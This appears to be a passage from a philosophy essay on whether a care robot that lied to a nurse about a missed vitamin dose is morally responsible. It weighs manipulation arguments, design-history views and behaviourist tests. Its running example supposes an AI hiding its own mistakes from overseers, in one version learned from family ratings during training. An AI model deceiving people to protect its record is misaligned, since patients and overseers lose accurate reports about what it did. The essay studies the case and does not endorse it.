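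Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault, and that saying "blame me" doesn't create any. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the robot would never have acted if nobody had vouched for it, so whoever vouched for it is indirectly at fault. This isn't convincing, since a burglar's parents aren't at fault for his burglaries just because he wouldn't exist without them. But the proposal can work without this reply. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the bank the money if the friend defaults, even though the guarantor didn't default. In the same way, a person who vouches for a care robot could owe the nurse an explanation and the patient compensation without having deceived anyone.

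Moltbook has tried something similar. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) originally made agents responsible for what they posted and owners responsible for monitoring them. In March, a few days after Meta bought the site, new terms made users take full responsibility for their agents' actions, as Digital Today reported. This formally closes the responsibility gap, but Champagne and Tonkens want a person to volunteer publicly for responsibility, whereas Moltbook's users accept a condition written by a company.

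Accepting responsibility in advance also depends on knowing what the responsibility covers. Suppose the patient's daughter had signed such an undertaking when the care robot arrived, and the technician then discovered the employee controlling it from the manufacturer's office. The daughter had vouched for a machine that made its own decisions, so her undertaking would not cover the employee's actions. Similarly, someone who guarantees a friend's loan does not agree to replace money that the bank's staff steal from the friend's account.

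## What if the control lay in how the machine was made?

A manufacturer that wanted the care robot to hide its mistakes could have built it to value a clean record above the patient's medicine and then left it alone, with no device in the casing. The technician would have found nothing unusual inside, and the robot would have told the nurse the same lie.

If an unused switch is a reason for concern, the robot's design is a stronger one, because the design played a part in the lie and the switch did not. Every robot has a design, so if other people's power over a robot is a reason not to blame it, perhaps nobody can blame any robot for anything. To avoid that conclusion, we need to know which histories allow a machine's acts to count as its own.

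Philosophers have argued about the human version of this problem for decades. In 1963 Richard Taylor imagined a physiologist who can make a man want anything by pressing buttons. One button makes him want to raise his hand, and another makes him want to squeeze the trigger of a rifle that the physiologist has aimed at a passer-by. Taylor was attacking the theory that people act freely whenever nothing stops them from doing what they want. The man does what he wants, but he is obviously a puppet. McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, points out that current theories require much more than this. Their critics still use Taylor's method, describing a manipulated person who meets all of a theory's conditions, such as Fischer's guidance control, and asking whether he still seems responsible.

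### Plum and Ernie

The best-known argument of this kind is Derk Pereboom's. In each of four stories, Professor Plum decides to kill White for selfish reasons. The stories, which De Marco and Cyr (2024) survey in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, differ in how he came to reason so selfishly:

- Case 1: Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain by remote control. Just before he starts to think about his situation, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Otherwise he would not have killed her.
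- Case 2: Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life to reason egoistically much of the time, so that he would make this decision in these circumstances.
- Case 3: Plum grew up in an egoistic society, which gave him the same tendencies.
- Case 4: Plum is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and he developed the same tendencies without any manipulators.

In all four cases Plum's reasoning responds to reasons, and he endorses the desires he acts on. Pereboom then argues roughly as follows:

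1. Plum is not responsible for the killing in Case 1.
2. No two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects responsibility.
3. So Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either.
4. The best explanation of his lack of responsibility in all four cases is that causes beyond his control determined his decision.
5. So nobody is responsible for a decision that causes beyond their control determined.

Most objections concern the first two steps. Pereboom defends step 2 by saying it can't matter whether the programming happened a few seconds or forty years before the decision.

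Alfred Mele's zygote argument gets from manipulation to ordinary life in one move. Diana, a goddess, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of her deterministic universe and its exact state, so she can work out which zygote would grow into a man who will bring the event about. She assembles that zygote in a woman called Mary. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks the matter over rationally and does what Diana planned. Kearns quotes a further detail of the case: if Ernie has any values that he can't shed, they play no part in his motive. The argument is short:

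1. Because of how Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible for anything they do.

This argument keeps Mele from endorsing compatibilism. Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, objects that its premises would establish only a correlation between determinism and the absence of free agents. They would not establish Mele's original conclusion that determinism takes people's freedom away. In step 4, Pereboom tries to explain why the agent isn't responsible. The household needs an explanation too, because a robot might lack responsibility for different reasons. Perhaps somebody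 planned what it would do, its software is deterministic, or it doesn't understand what is wrong with lying.

### Four histories for one lie

We can imagine a similar series of histories for the care robot. In each, it lies in October because it puts its record ahead of a missed vitamin pill, though it would have admitted missing a heart drug.

- Button: As the nurse arrives, an employee of the manufacturer presses a button that makes the robot put its record first, knowing that it will then decide to lie.
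- Factory setting: Engineers gave the robot this priority before delivery so that it would hide small errors.
- Slanted training: The manufacturer trained the robot on thousands of examples of carers who hid small mistakes and got away with it. The robot learned the priority, as the manufacturer had planned.
- Ordinary training: The manufacturer rewarded the robot during training whenever test families gave it high ratings. They gave lower ratings to robots that admitted mistakes, so it learned the same priority. Nobody planned this or noticed it.

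The button is a kind of operator control that works through the robot's own reasoning. This makes the lie more attributable to the robot than if the employee had spoken through its loudspeaker, but perhaps not enough to count as the robot's own.

### Soft-line replies

Compatibilists who still want to blame the Plum of Case 4 can reply to Pereboom in two ways. They can accept that the manipulated Plum is not responsible and look for a relevant difference between him and ordinary people (a soft-line reply), or they can accept that he is responsible (a hard-line reply).

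On Robyn Repko Waller's soft-line view, which Gudmunsen (2023) discusses in *Artificial Moral Agency*, people deserve less blame for an act if somebody else effectively intended it and intervened to bring it about. On this view, the robot has an excuse in every history except ordinary training, where nobody intended it to lie.

But an accident can change someone's character just as a manipulator can. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, a very kind woman until a strange electromagnetic storm changes her character overnight. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, thinks it over and does it. If Natalie is not responsible, the reason can't be that somebody manipulated her.

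Mele compares Chuck, who deliberately trained himself to enjoy killing, with Sally, who was one of the kindest people on Earth until psychologists gave her Chuck's values while she slept. The two may reason in the same way when they kill, but a *bypassing* view can excuse Sally, who had no part in becoming a killer, because the change bypassed her own capacities for controlling her mental life.

Bypassing views have trouble with Ernie's case instead, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. On these views, the robot has an excuse for the lie that the button caused. But if it had no control over its values until its training was complete, it has no excuse in the other three histories. A manufacturer could therefore shift the blame onto its robots by tampering with them before delivery.

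Buckareff takes a soft line in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, arguing that what a person does under direct manipulation is not an exercise of her intentional agency. If so, the button would mean that the nurse could not even attribute the lie to the robot, let alone hold it accountable.

McKenna thinks soft-line replies to Pereboom are ill-advised. The main worry, as De Marco and Cyr explain it, is that whatever condition a compatibilist proposes, an opponent can probably invent a new victim who meets it.

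Kearns poses a dilemma for his opponents. If the manipulation is what excuses Plum, then ordinary people, whom nobody has manipulated, differ from him after all. If it isn't, there should be examples of determined agents who haven't been manipulated and who still intuitively aren't responsible. Kearns tries several such examples and finds that they do not produce the intuition.

Manipulation can also seem to excuse someone when determinism is false. Suppose there had been a small chance, which nothing determined, that the robot would shut down just before it decided to lie. Pressing the button would then not have guaranteed the lie, but the robot's excuse seems just as good as before. So anyone who wants to excuse the robot because of the button should not rely on determinism alone.

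### Hard-line replies

Frankfurt takes the hard line on nearly every case of this kind. He thinks responsibility depends on what is happening in the agent when she acts, whatever caused her to be that way. McKenna defends the hard line more subtly, by running Pereboom's series backwards. He argues that someone with an open mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum of Case 4 is responsible, so she should suspend judgement about him. If no two neighbouring cases differ in a relevant way, she should suspend judgement about Case 1 too.

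Compatibilists often support this reversal with examples of real people whose values changed in ways they didn't foresee or control, such as some new parents and religious converts. McKenna adds that our intuitions developed alongside ordinary practices and may not settle very unusual cases. Experiments such as those in *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* are relevant to that possibility.

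McKenna's reversal is a weaker argument for the robot's responsibility than for Plum's. Case 4 is a good place to start because we already treat ordinary adults as responsible, but we have no such settled practice with ordinarily trained robots. Running the robot's series backwards shows only that if the ordinarily trained robot is responsible, the others may be too.

Fischer takes a soft line on Case 1 and a hard line on Case 2 and Ernie. He thinks the mechanism that the neuroscientists switch on in Case 1 is not Plum's own, but that one they programmed from the start of his life may be. In *Zygote Argument Remixed* he replaces Diana with an ordinary couple who conceive Ernie intending that he will do a certain thing thirty years later. Their intention seems irrelevant to whether he is responsible for doing it. Similarly, if a couple has a child so that somebody will one day run the family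 farm, and he grows up to run it well, he still deserves the credit.

The table shows which histories would excuse the robot on each view, assuming it is otherwise a moral agent and its software is deterministic.

| View | Button | Factory setting | Slanted training | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereboom | Excused | Excused | Excused | Excused |
| Manipulator-focused views | Excused | Excused | Excused | Not excused |
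| Bypassing views and Fischer | Excused | Not excused | Not excused | Not excused |
| Frankfurt and other hard-liners | Not excused | Not excused | Not excused | Not excused |

No view in the table makes an ordinary design history a better excuse than the button. That seems right, because a lie the robot told only because of the button reveals little about what it is usually like. The factory-set robot had the same priority all year and will still have it tomorrow, so the nurse has much better grounds for calling it deceitful. Whether it had a fair chance to become less deceitful is a separate question. McKenna has suggested that people whose values somebody changed in mid-life can be as responsible as anyone else for what they then do, but not for the characters they act from. The nurse could similarly blame the factory-set robot for the lie but not for being the sort of robot that tells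 such lies.

Some philosophers think manipulation reduces blame without removing it. Patrick Todd argues that even a reduction would be enough to refute compatibilism, since an ordinary person in a deterministic world would then deserve less blame too. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney reply that a compatibilist can accept that determinism reduces blame. So one option for the nurse is to be somewhat less angry.

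The manufacturer is in no position to be angry. Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic universe, knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it, and then blames Ernie. Todd thinks God has no standing to do this, and that the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. His critics suggest that God is too involved in the murder to complain about it. Their explanation suits the robot better, because it disqualifies the manufacturer who planned the lie from blaming the robot, but not the nurse who believed it.

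### Ted's guns

Several writers on machines would excuse the robot in all four histories because somebody made it. The course notes *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* argue for this with the story of Ted, a paranoid survivalist. Ted guards the door of his shack with a gun for twenty hours, until he nods off and wakes in a fright. He then rigs strings and pulleys so that the gun will fire when anyone opens the door. If it kills the postman, Ted belongs in a secure psychiatric hospital, and nobody would blame the strings and pulleys.

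Ted next builds R2D3, a robot on wheels with three guns. It compares faces with a database of friends, and adds anyone whom Ted talks to calmly at the door. This protects the regular postman, but he falls ill and R2D3 kills his substitute. The notes conclude that R2D3 should go to the scrap heap, but only to prevent further deaths, and that Ted is still the one who belongs in hospital. The general argument is this:

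1. Every agent has original agency.
2. Anything that somebody designed and programmed has only derived agency.
3. Nothing that has only derived agency has original agency.
4. Every machine is something that somebody designed and programmed.
5. So no machine is an agent.

According to the notes, if one machine designs another, the second machine's agency is derived more indirectly. If a machine learned from rewards and punishments, its agency derives from whoever gave them.

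The examples support this argument less than they seem to. R2D3 matches faces and shoots, so it would fail most tests of moral agency even if nobody had designed it. A better test would be a robot that could work out that a stranger with a mailbag meant no harm. According to the notes, if R2D3 had sensibly spared the substitute, its designer would deserve the praise. But Ted built R2D3 to shoot strangers and kept making it stricter about who counted as a friend, so he would deserve no praise for mercy he had tried to prevent. This doesn't show that R2D3 would deserve the praise, only that it doesn't automatically go to the designer.

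### Tracing the rules back

Patrick Hew offers a more exact test in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014). A mousetrap follows a rule: if the pressure on the trigger passes a certain point, spring. People supplied that rule, so people hold all the responsibility for what the trap does. To apply the test to another system, we ask what supplied its rules, then what supplied the rules of each supplier, and so on:

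robot's rules ← learning program ← human programmer

If every chain leads, after a finite number of steps, to humans outside the system, the system is not a moral agent and those humans are responsible for it. A system that passes this test might still fail to be a moral agent for some other reason.

Learning from experience may change how the robot behaves, but it does not help the robot pass, because the program that makes the changes stays as the programmer wrote it. Hew says the same of self-modifying code and existing forms of artificial evolution. To pass, a system would have to rewrite even the rules by which it rewrites itself, so that the chain of rules formed a loop. Hew suggests that neural networks might one day do this, but not if humans train their connections. The agent MJ Rathbun, which could edit its own personality file, would also fail if the underlying model that did the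 editing stayed fixed.

Hew's reviewers asked how an adult human passes the test. Hew answers that a woman in her right mind supplies some of her own rules, so the chain of suppliers leads directly back to her. But a robot that drops a rule after thinking about it also supplies some of its own rules. Hew would say that the robot's way of thinking came from outside, but so did the woman's, through her genes and her parents. The clearest remaining difference is that her genes came from natural selection rather than an engineer, and this difference in origin does not show that she governs herself any better.

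### Aims that the robot cannot drop

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They still doubt that it would be responsible, because they accept that whether people are autonomous depends partly on how they came to have their values. Philosophers call this a historical condition.

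They take the condition from Mele, who compares two philosophers. Ann happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth is just as talented but has chosen a more varied life. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth reflects on her new life and fully approves of it, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous.

Mele's explanation is that a value is not authentically someone's own if it is compelled, which means roughly that she can't shed it and didn't arrange this herself. He extends this to values an agent has from the beginning, as when a devil creates someone with values she can never shed. Hakli and Mäkelä think every robot is in this position. A learning robot needs something to aim at, such as a reward function (a formula that scores how well it is doing), or it would have no motivation to learn or do anything else.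 Engineers chose the formula, the robot can't shed it, and everything the robot learns depends on it.

Hakli and Mäkelä contrast the robot with a soldier's son who takes over his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing he grows uneasy, reconsiders his life and becomes a peace activist. They wonder whether we can even imagine a robot doing the same.

A reward function may have caused the robot to put its record first, but that doesn't mean the robot can't drop this priority now. The technician could show it that a patient came to harm after another robot concealed a missed dose. If the robot then started to report its own mistakes because of that harm, and not because somebody had rewarded it for reporting them, it would have shed the value behind its lie. It would still have other values that it couldn't shed. Mele's description of Ernie allows for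 such values as long as they play no part in the act, so the technician would also have to find out whether they played any part in the lie.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing machines with companies. People create both for a purpose, and both can weigh options and identify harms. Many philosophers hold companies responsible, so machines could seemingly be responsible too. Courtenage objects that designing a machine resembles what Robert Kane calls covert nonconstraining control, in which a controller secretly gives somebody desires that will lead him to do what the controller wants. The victim doesn't feel forced, because he is doing what he wants.

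According to Courtenage, companies escape this objection because they are made up of people whose wills the company's design did not create. A board can rewrite the company's rules because its members care about something the founders never considered, whereas a robot that rewrites its own code has only the standards its design gave it. Randomness would not free the robot either, since it did not choose to let chance decide.

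Courtenage thinks a machine's users and supervisors are outside it, whereas a company's members are parts of it. But an employee who chooses the robot's acts all day looks more like a part of the machine than its supervisor. Oddly, then, the robot and its operator together might be responsible in the way a small company is, while a robot that makes its own decisions is not.

Courtenage allows that some machines could be responsible. If a design is abstract enough, its influence on the machine's behaviour might be too weak to excuse the machine. The example is a robot whose general goal is to make people happy by being happy itself, and which has to learn how from people who seem happy. Courtenage does not say where the threshold lies, but a care robot with the general aim of satisfying its household is plausibly nearer to it than one whose engineers specifically told it to hide missed pills.

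### Genes and upbringing

People don't choose their genes or their parents any more than robots choose their engineers. If an unchosen origin excuses the robot, it seems to excuse everyone. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of influence matters. They argue that people can be autonomous even if external causes determine their characters, as long as those causes don't work like Beth's brainwashing.

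But Hakli and Mäkelä also say that a value can be compelled even if no other agent is its source, as it can on Mele's account. So they can't dismiss genes merely because nobody designed them. Most people can't stop wanting food or minding pain, and these aims guide a child's learning much as a reward function guides a robot's. If these aims don't make everything a person later does inauthentic, Hakli and Mäkelä need another reason to think that a reward function makes everything a robot later does inauthentic.

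Huoranszki, in *Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency*, argues that having no control over one's own zygote undermines responsibility only in exceptional conditions. On this view, ordinary people can still be responsible for what they do, but we would still need to know whether being made in a factory is one of the exceptions.

Gudmunsen thinks it usually is, for a reason that doesn't apply to genes. On this view, an agent is not responsible for an act whose *causal source* is something another agent did. The causal source, an idea Gudmunsen takes from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, is the earlier factor on which the act depends most reliably across a range of circumstances. Parents only pass on genes that evolution and chance have shaped, so conceiving a child doesn't make them the causal source of what the child later does. Upbringing usually accounts for only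 some of a person's acts, although someone a cult has indoctrinated from birth may not be responsible for much. But an engineer is usually the causal source of most of what a robot does.

Gudmunsen accepts a surprising consequence of this, which is that Beth would be autonomous if an electrical field had changed her values by accident, but is not autonomous after the dean's brainwashing. Yet she would have the same values in both cases, and no more say in acquiring them in one than in the other. Fischer finds it unclear why another agent's involvement should affect someone's responsibility, and the comparison supports him. We can blame the dean for the brainwashing, but that doesn't in itself make Beth less responsible.

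The test also gives strange results for the care robot. Suppose the manufacturer worked hard to make its robots honest about property, and would have kept adjusting them until they were. Then the manufacturer is probably the causal source of the purse's return. In the ordinary-training history, however, the lie depended on a quirk in how hundreds of families gave ratings, and the manufacturer never aimed at it. The lie might therefore be more the robot's own than the good deed was. The patient would have to give up her gratitude while the nurse kept her anger, the reverse of what Wolf's view suggested. Gudmunsen would probably not accept this, because on Gudmunsen's account the designers of today's learning machines are still the causal source of what those machines do.

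### What learning and evolution could change

Hew, Courtenage, and Hakli and Mäkelä are right that learning doesn't give a robot a starting point of its own, but no human has one either. Learning can still help explain particular acts. The technician could put copies of the robot, as it was on delivery, into several other homes. If they all learn to conceal missed pills, the cause is probably how the factory made them. If only the patient's robot does so, because her daughter scolded it whenever it admitted a mistake, the household helped to cause the lie.

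A robot is no freer when it learns from the daughter than when it learns from an engineer. It matters more whether the robot has had a chance to unlearn the lesson. Most adults have seen their lies hurt somebody and have had many opportunities to change. A robot that has spent months with a patient, has seen what happens when she misses her medicine, and can revise its priorities has also had some opportunity, while a new robot has had none. If accountability requires a fair chance to do better, as Watson holds, this experience should make the robot somewhat more accountable, even though somebody else designed the learning process.

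Gudmunsen proposes letting robots evolve, so that the causal source of their acts is natural selection rather than an engineer. Choosing a robot's desires at random would be less promising, because an engineer would still have written the list of options. But evolution requires some criterion for which robots survive. If the manufacturer breeds only from robots that families rate highly, it is still shaping them for its own purposes, and by the reasoning of both Hew and the Corpus Christi notes, nothing important has changed. If it lets them evolve without any such aim, they may develop their own values, but there is no reason to expect those values to include looking after patients.

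## Can observable behaviour settle the matter, or must we know the mechanism?

The patient and the nurse spent a year judging the care robot by what it did, and then the technician looked inside it. If the technician tells them that it was never a moral agent, it isn't obvious that they should trust this over their own experience, since we thank a neighbour for returning a purse without first examining his brain.

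The best-known argument for judging machines by their conduct comes from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They hold that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. What matters is how it looks at a chosen *level of abstraction*, which is the set of features of a system that an observer has chosen to take into account. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, explains that something is an agent at a given level if an observer at that level would find three properties in it:

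- Interactivity: it and its surroundings act on each other.
- Autonomy: it can change its own state without an outside trigger.
- Adaptability: its experience can change the rules by which it changes state.

Someone watching half a minute of video would see a postbox as only interactive, a pendulum as only autonomous, and a human being as having all three properties.

On this theory, an agent is also a moral agent if it can do things that cause good or evil. Floridi imagines two agents, H and W, who look after hospital patients and revise their procedures when treatments fail. H kills a patient, and W cures one. One agent is a human and the other is a machine, but we can't tell which from the description, so Floridi concludes that both are moral agents. By the same reasoning, the care robot is a moral agent too.

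Whether the care robot counts as good depends on a threshold, which observers set by choosing what to measure and how much failure to tolerate. Suppose the robot had to give 1,460 doses in a year, missed one, and made a false report to the nurse. A household that tolerates failure in 1 per cent of doses will call it good, while one that tolerates no false reports will call it bad. Floridi leaves the tolerance to human ethical judgement, so the threshold expresses the household's moral standards but doesn't help the household choose them.

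### A machine made of matchboxes

Floridi uses Menace, a device that Donald Michie described in 1961, to show what happens when someone looks inside a machine. Menace learns to play noughts and crosses using 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face. Coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves, and a bead drawn at random decides the move. The person running it removes the beads that led to a loss and adds more beads of the winning colours after a win. After enough games, Menace never loses.

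Someone who watches a single game can't see Menace learn, so at that level it isn't adaptable. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its way of playing change, and at that level it is an agent. Someone who can see the boxes and the instructions finds only a fixed rule for moving beads around, so at that level Menace isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

The household has seen only the robot's behaviour, like someone who watched the tournament, while the technician has seen its mechanism, like someone who looked at the matchboxes. It would be strange if reading the robot's code in December made the lie it told in October any less its own. Floridi can reply that nothing about the robot has changed, only the level at which someone describes it. People choose a level for a purpose, and they have to justify the choice. Floridi also warns against assuming that the more detailed level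 must be the right one. If tracing a machine's behaviour to its design were enough to show that it isn't a moral agent, neuroscience might one day show the same about us.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, nevertheless think that the designer can see something that the user can't. They picture an artificial agent that runs on a table of instructions. If the agent can't modify the table, the designer can see a difference between it and a human being. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the agent can rewrite the whole table, they argue, the designer keeps a strong responsibility.

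Their second conclusion can be true whether or not the robot is also a moral agent, since two parties can be responsible for the same lie. The first puts too much weight on learning, as does Floridi's requirement of adaptability. A woman whose brain injury prevents her from forming new memories can still lie for a reason. The capacity to answer differently if the reasons were different matters more, and a mechanism that never changes can have that capacity.

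*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* (2012), a critique of Floridi's work with Sanders, gives as its central objection that no level of abstraction is the natural one, and that the level Floridi and Sanders pick for morality is too artificial and too simple. If no level is natural, the household has to start from what it wants to know. A safety inspector who wants to prevent another missed dose may need only the robot's record. The nurse wants to know whether to be angry, and Floridi's theory helps her less than it first appears to.

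Floridi calls an agent "accountable" if it is the source of some good or evil, which is a much weaker condition than being morally responsible for it. He says it would be ridiculous to praise or blame today's artificial agents. HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is accountable in his sense, but it would deserve blame only if it also had a mental life. A search-and-rescue dog is likewise a moral agent because it saves people, even though it thinks it is playing a game. When an artificial agent does harm, Floridi recommends modifying, isolating or deleting it, much as antivirus software treats an infected file.

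In Strawson's terms, these are responses from the objective attitude. Instead of calling artefacts moral agents, Brey (2014) uses the more modest term "moral factor" for a thing that contributes to morally important outcomes. That term fits Floridi's email filter better. Floridi has shown that we can evaluate a machine's conduct without knowing its mechanism, but even he requires more than conduct for blame.

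### From moral status to responsibility

Danaher defends behaviour as evidence on a different question, whether a machine has moral status. His *ethical behaviourism* holds that observable behaviour is sufficient evidence for that status. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, he argues that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like a being that has moral status, we should give the robot the same status.

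Danaher doesn't deny that a robot's inner life matters. Perhaps only beings that can feel have moral status. But we can't observe anyone's feelings directly, so we have to infer them from behaviour. He imagines someone who learns from a doctor that their spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. The spouse is as loving as before, and it would be cruel to treat them as a thing because of what the doctor found.

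In philosophy, a *zombie* is a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Danaher thinks we should treat a zombie as we would treat anybody else. When a reviewer asked about a confirmed zombie, Danaher answered that there could be no such case, because no evidence that a being lacks experiences could be strong enough to outweigh its behaviour. He also counts the observable workings of the brain as behaviour, so his view allows us to look inside.

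On Danaher's view, a hidden switch doesn't threaten the robot's moral status. He considers the objection that robots will have owners who control them, and replies that human beings once owned and controlled other human beings, and this didn't lessen the moral status of the people who were owned.

Danaher, in *What Matters for Moral Status*, describes his approach as a general strategy, which he has also applied to whether a robot can be a friend or a lover. Extending it to responsibility takes more work, because an infant's cries are good evidence that it can be wronged but no evidence that it can do wrong. The household would have to compare the robot with responsible adults and look for the behaviour that distinguishes those adults from infants, such as giving reasons, recognising excuses and making amends.

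Another difference is that moral status belongs to a being, whereas responsibility is for particular acts. Suppose the robot behaved just like a responsible adult all year, except for one minute when an employee took control and told the lie through its loudspeaker. The robot's behaviour would still closely resemble an adult's overall, but the lie wouldn't be the robot's. A behaviourist can deal with this case by observing the employee as well as the robot. But the evidence then has to show what produced the lie, which a general resemblance between the robot and a person can't do.

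Mistakes about suffering and mistakes about agency also have different consequences. If we are unsure whether a robot can suffer, some generosity seems wise, although Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, points out that people could waste care on robots when other people need it. Generosity about agency can let the guilty escape blame. If the nurse is too ready to treat the robot as the liar, she may never ask what the manufacturer did.

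### The right behaviour from the wrong mechanism

The classic objection to relying on behaviour is a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, uses a version of it against Danaher. At any moment a person can tell apart only a finite number of things that might be happening to her, so in principle someone could list every course her life might take and what she would do at each point. A chip containing that list could then control a body. This "Blockhead twin" would behave like her in every situation, but it would only be looking up its next move. If we could save only one of them from a boulder, Köhler says, we should clearly save the woman.

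In Christopher Peacocke's variation, a distant computer controls a human body by radio. The computer stores what a typical person with that body's history would do in each situation, and makes the body do it.

The distance between the body and the computer in Peacocke's case doesn't matter. If the care robot's ordinary reasoning ran on a server in the manufacturer's basement, the lie would still have come from that reasoning, and we would only have to say that the agent was the robot and the server together. Peacocke's body is a poor candidate for agency because the computer has an answer ready for every occasion and never has to work one out. The case also differs from operator control, since no employee is deciding what the body does and any thinking that went into the answers took place before the body moved.

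Danaher can reply that Blockhead doesn't behave like a person, because he counts the workings of a brain as behaviour and Blockhead's chip contains nothing like them. Köhler thinks Danaher can't give this reply and stay neutral, because it makes his view pick out the same beings as functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right part in connecting what happens to a creature, what it does and its other mental states. So ethical behaviourism is plausible only if something like functionalism is true, and many philosophers doubt that it is.

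One reason for doubt is another example that Köhler adapts from Block. Everyone on Earth gets a phone and a list of instructions, and each person does the job of a single neuron by calling other people when called. Together they run a robot body that behaves like a human being. Functionalists have to say that this system has a mind, which many people find hard to believe. Köhler also mentions theories on which mental states require an evolutionary history. If one of those is true, even *Star Trek*'s Data has no mental states, however human his behaviour is.

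This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to avoid the philosophy of mind altogether. It gives the household less to worry about, because nobody could build a Blockhead robot. Suppose the robot could distinguish only ten different things that might happen in each second. After one minute, its list would already need an entry for each of

10 × 10 × … × 10 (sixty times) = 10⁶⁰

different histories, and the whole Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. A robot that copes sensibly with a year of surprises can't be getting all its answers from a list of this kind.

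The robot could still be producing this behaviour by simpler means. The manufacturer might have written a touching script for returning lost property, because families tell their friends about such things, and left everything else to a much cruder program. The return of her property, which seems to be the patient's best evidence of the robot's concern, would then be her least reliable evidence.

### What best explains the behaviour?

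Smids argues that Danaher's method, at its strongest, is an inference to the best explanation. When somebody kicks a dog, it yelps and shrinks away, and the best explanation is that it feels pain. A robot dog might do exactly the same, either because it feels pain or because its designers made it act as if it did. Smids thinks the second explanation is far more plausible, since nobody knows how to build a robot that feels pain, and doing so would not improve the robot dog's behaviour.

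Smids says that if we are looking for the best explanation, we have no reason to leave out what we know about the designers' intentions or what the robot is made of. A real dog shares an evolutionary history with us and has a nervous system like ours, which both support the conclusion that it feels pain. The household could use similar evidence. If the technician found a memo telling engineers to make the robot sound worried about customers' belongings, the patient should be less confident that it was worried about hers.

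However, the two explanations compete less when the question is about agency. Making a robot yelp is much easier than making it feel pain, so the yelp is weak evidence of pain. But making a robot act as though it responds to reasons, in thousands of situations that nobody planned for, may be no easier than making it respond to reasons. Engineers following a memo that says "make it seem thoughtful" may therefore have built a robot that really did think things over. The more varied the robot's good judgement was during the year, the less Smids's alternative explains its apparent agency, though it may explain its apparent feelings just as well.

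Danaher grants that his method can take the form of an inference to the best explanation, and that nobody can look for evidence of moral status without some idea of what moral status depends on. But he still thinks non-behavioural evidence is less reliable and so can't defeat behavioural evidence.

Henry Shevlin proposes a compromise, which Danaher discusses in the same article. Shevlin would grant moral status to a machine that is *cognitively* equivalent to a being that has it, judging by things like its memory, its grasp of other minds and its way of registering what is desirable. He worries that a crafty engineer could build a machine to pass a list of behavioural tests and do little else. He also describes an imaginary sea slug that reacts to injury as a more complex animal would, but only through mechanisms in its skin. Most people would hesitate to say that the slug is in pain.

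Danaher answers that people can cheat any test, including tests of internal processes. Lie detectors measure the body rather than the voice, and people beat them by controlling their breathing. He compares the slug with people whose brains lack certain structures because of congenital hydrocephalus. Some of them behave quite normally, and a brain scan should not make anyone doubt their moral status. More fundamentally, scientists learned what parts of the brain do by observing how people behaved when those parts were damaged. Evidence about cognition therefore rests on behaviour, and he concludes that "it's behaviour all the way down".

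That is a fair description of how neuroscience began, but it only partly fits the care robot. If the robot's judgement depends on a trained neural network, the technician may have to run experiments to learn what each part does, as a neuroscientist would. But the standby device's designers could have left a circuit diagram, and the technician could learn from it exactly what the device would have done in October, although the device has never done anything. Danaher may want to count the diagram as observable too. But if everything a technician could read or measure is behaviour, hardly anyone disagrees with him about using behaviour as evidence.

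### What pressing the switch adds

Most of what the technician has learned about the robot came from pressing the switch and watching. The robot agrees to give a double dose when the obedience switch is on, and makes the bed without a pause when the display switch is on. A behaviourist can treat these as further observations and revise the earlier verdict, so the hidden switch gives less support than it seems to for the view that we must know the mechanism.

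Danaher illustrates such a revision with a friend who limps into your office complaining about a sore leg. The next day you see them running up and down the street, and you conclude that they were faking. You didn't need to examine the leg, because their later behaviour corrected the impression the limp gave.

But the household wants to know about last year, when nobody had pressed the switch, and the robot's behaviour under the switch is evidence about that only if we know what the switch changed. The switch might suspend a mechanism that had been weighing orders against the patient's safety. Or the robot might always have been ready to follow any order, and the switch might just turn off a separate filter that blocked certain words and played a recorded refusal. If the technician tries only an order to double the dose, the robot will refuse before the switch is pressed and obey afterwards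 in both cases.

The earlier test with a changed prescription could separate them, because a filter that reacts to the words "double dose" will still refuse after the prescription changes, and will miss an order to "give her the morning pills again". Reading the code might separate them in five minutes. Used this way, the mechanism is evidence about how the robot would behave in situations nobody has tried, so behaviourists have good reason to want it.

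A small calculation shows how much each control should matter as evidence. Suppose that before the robot arrived, the household thought there was a 5 per cent chance that a robot of this kind weighs reasons for itself rather than merely seeming to. The robot's conduct over the year then raised that to 50 per cent. Each discovery changes the odds by the formula given earlier for the stop switch. The table repeats the stop switch's figures for comparison. All the probabilities are assumptions.

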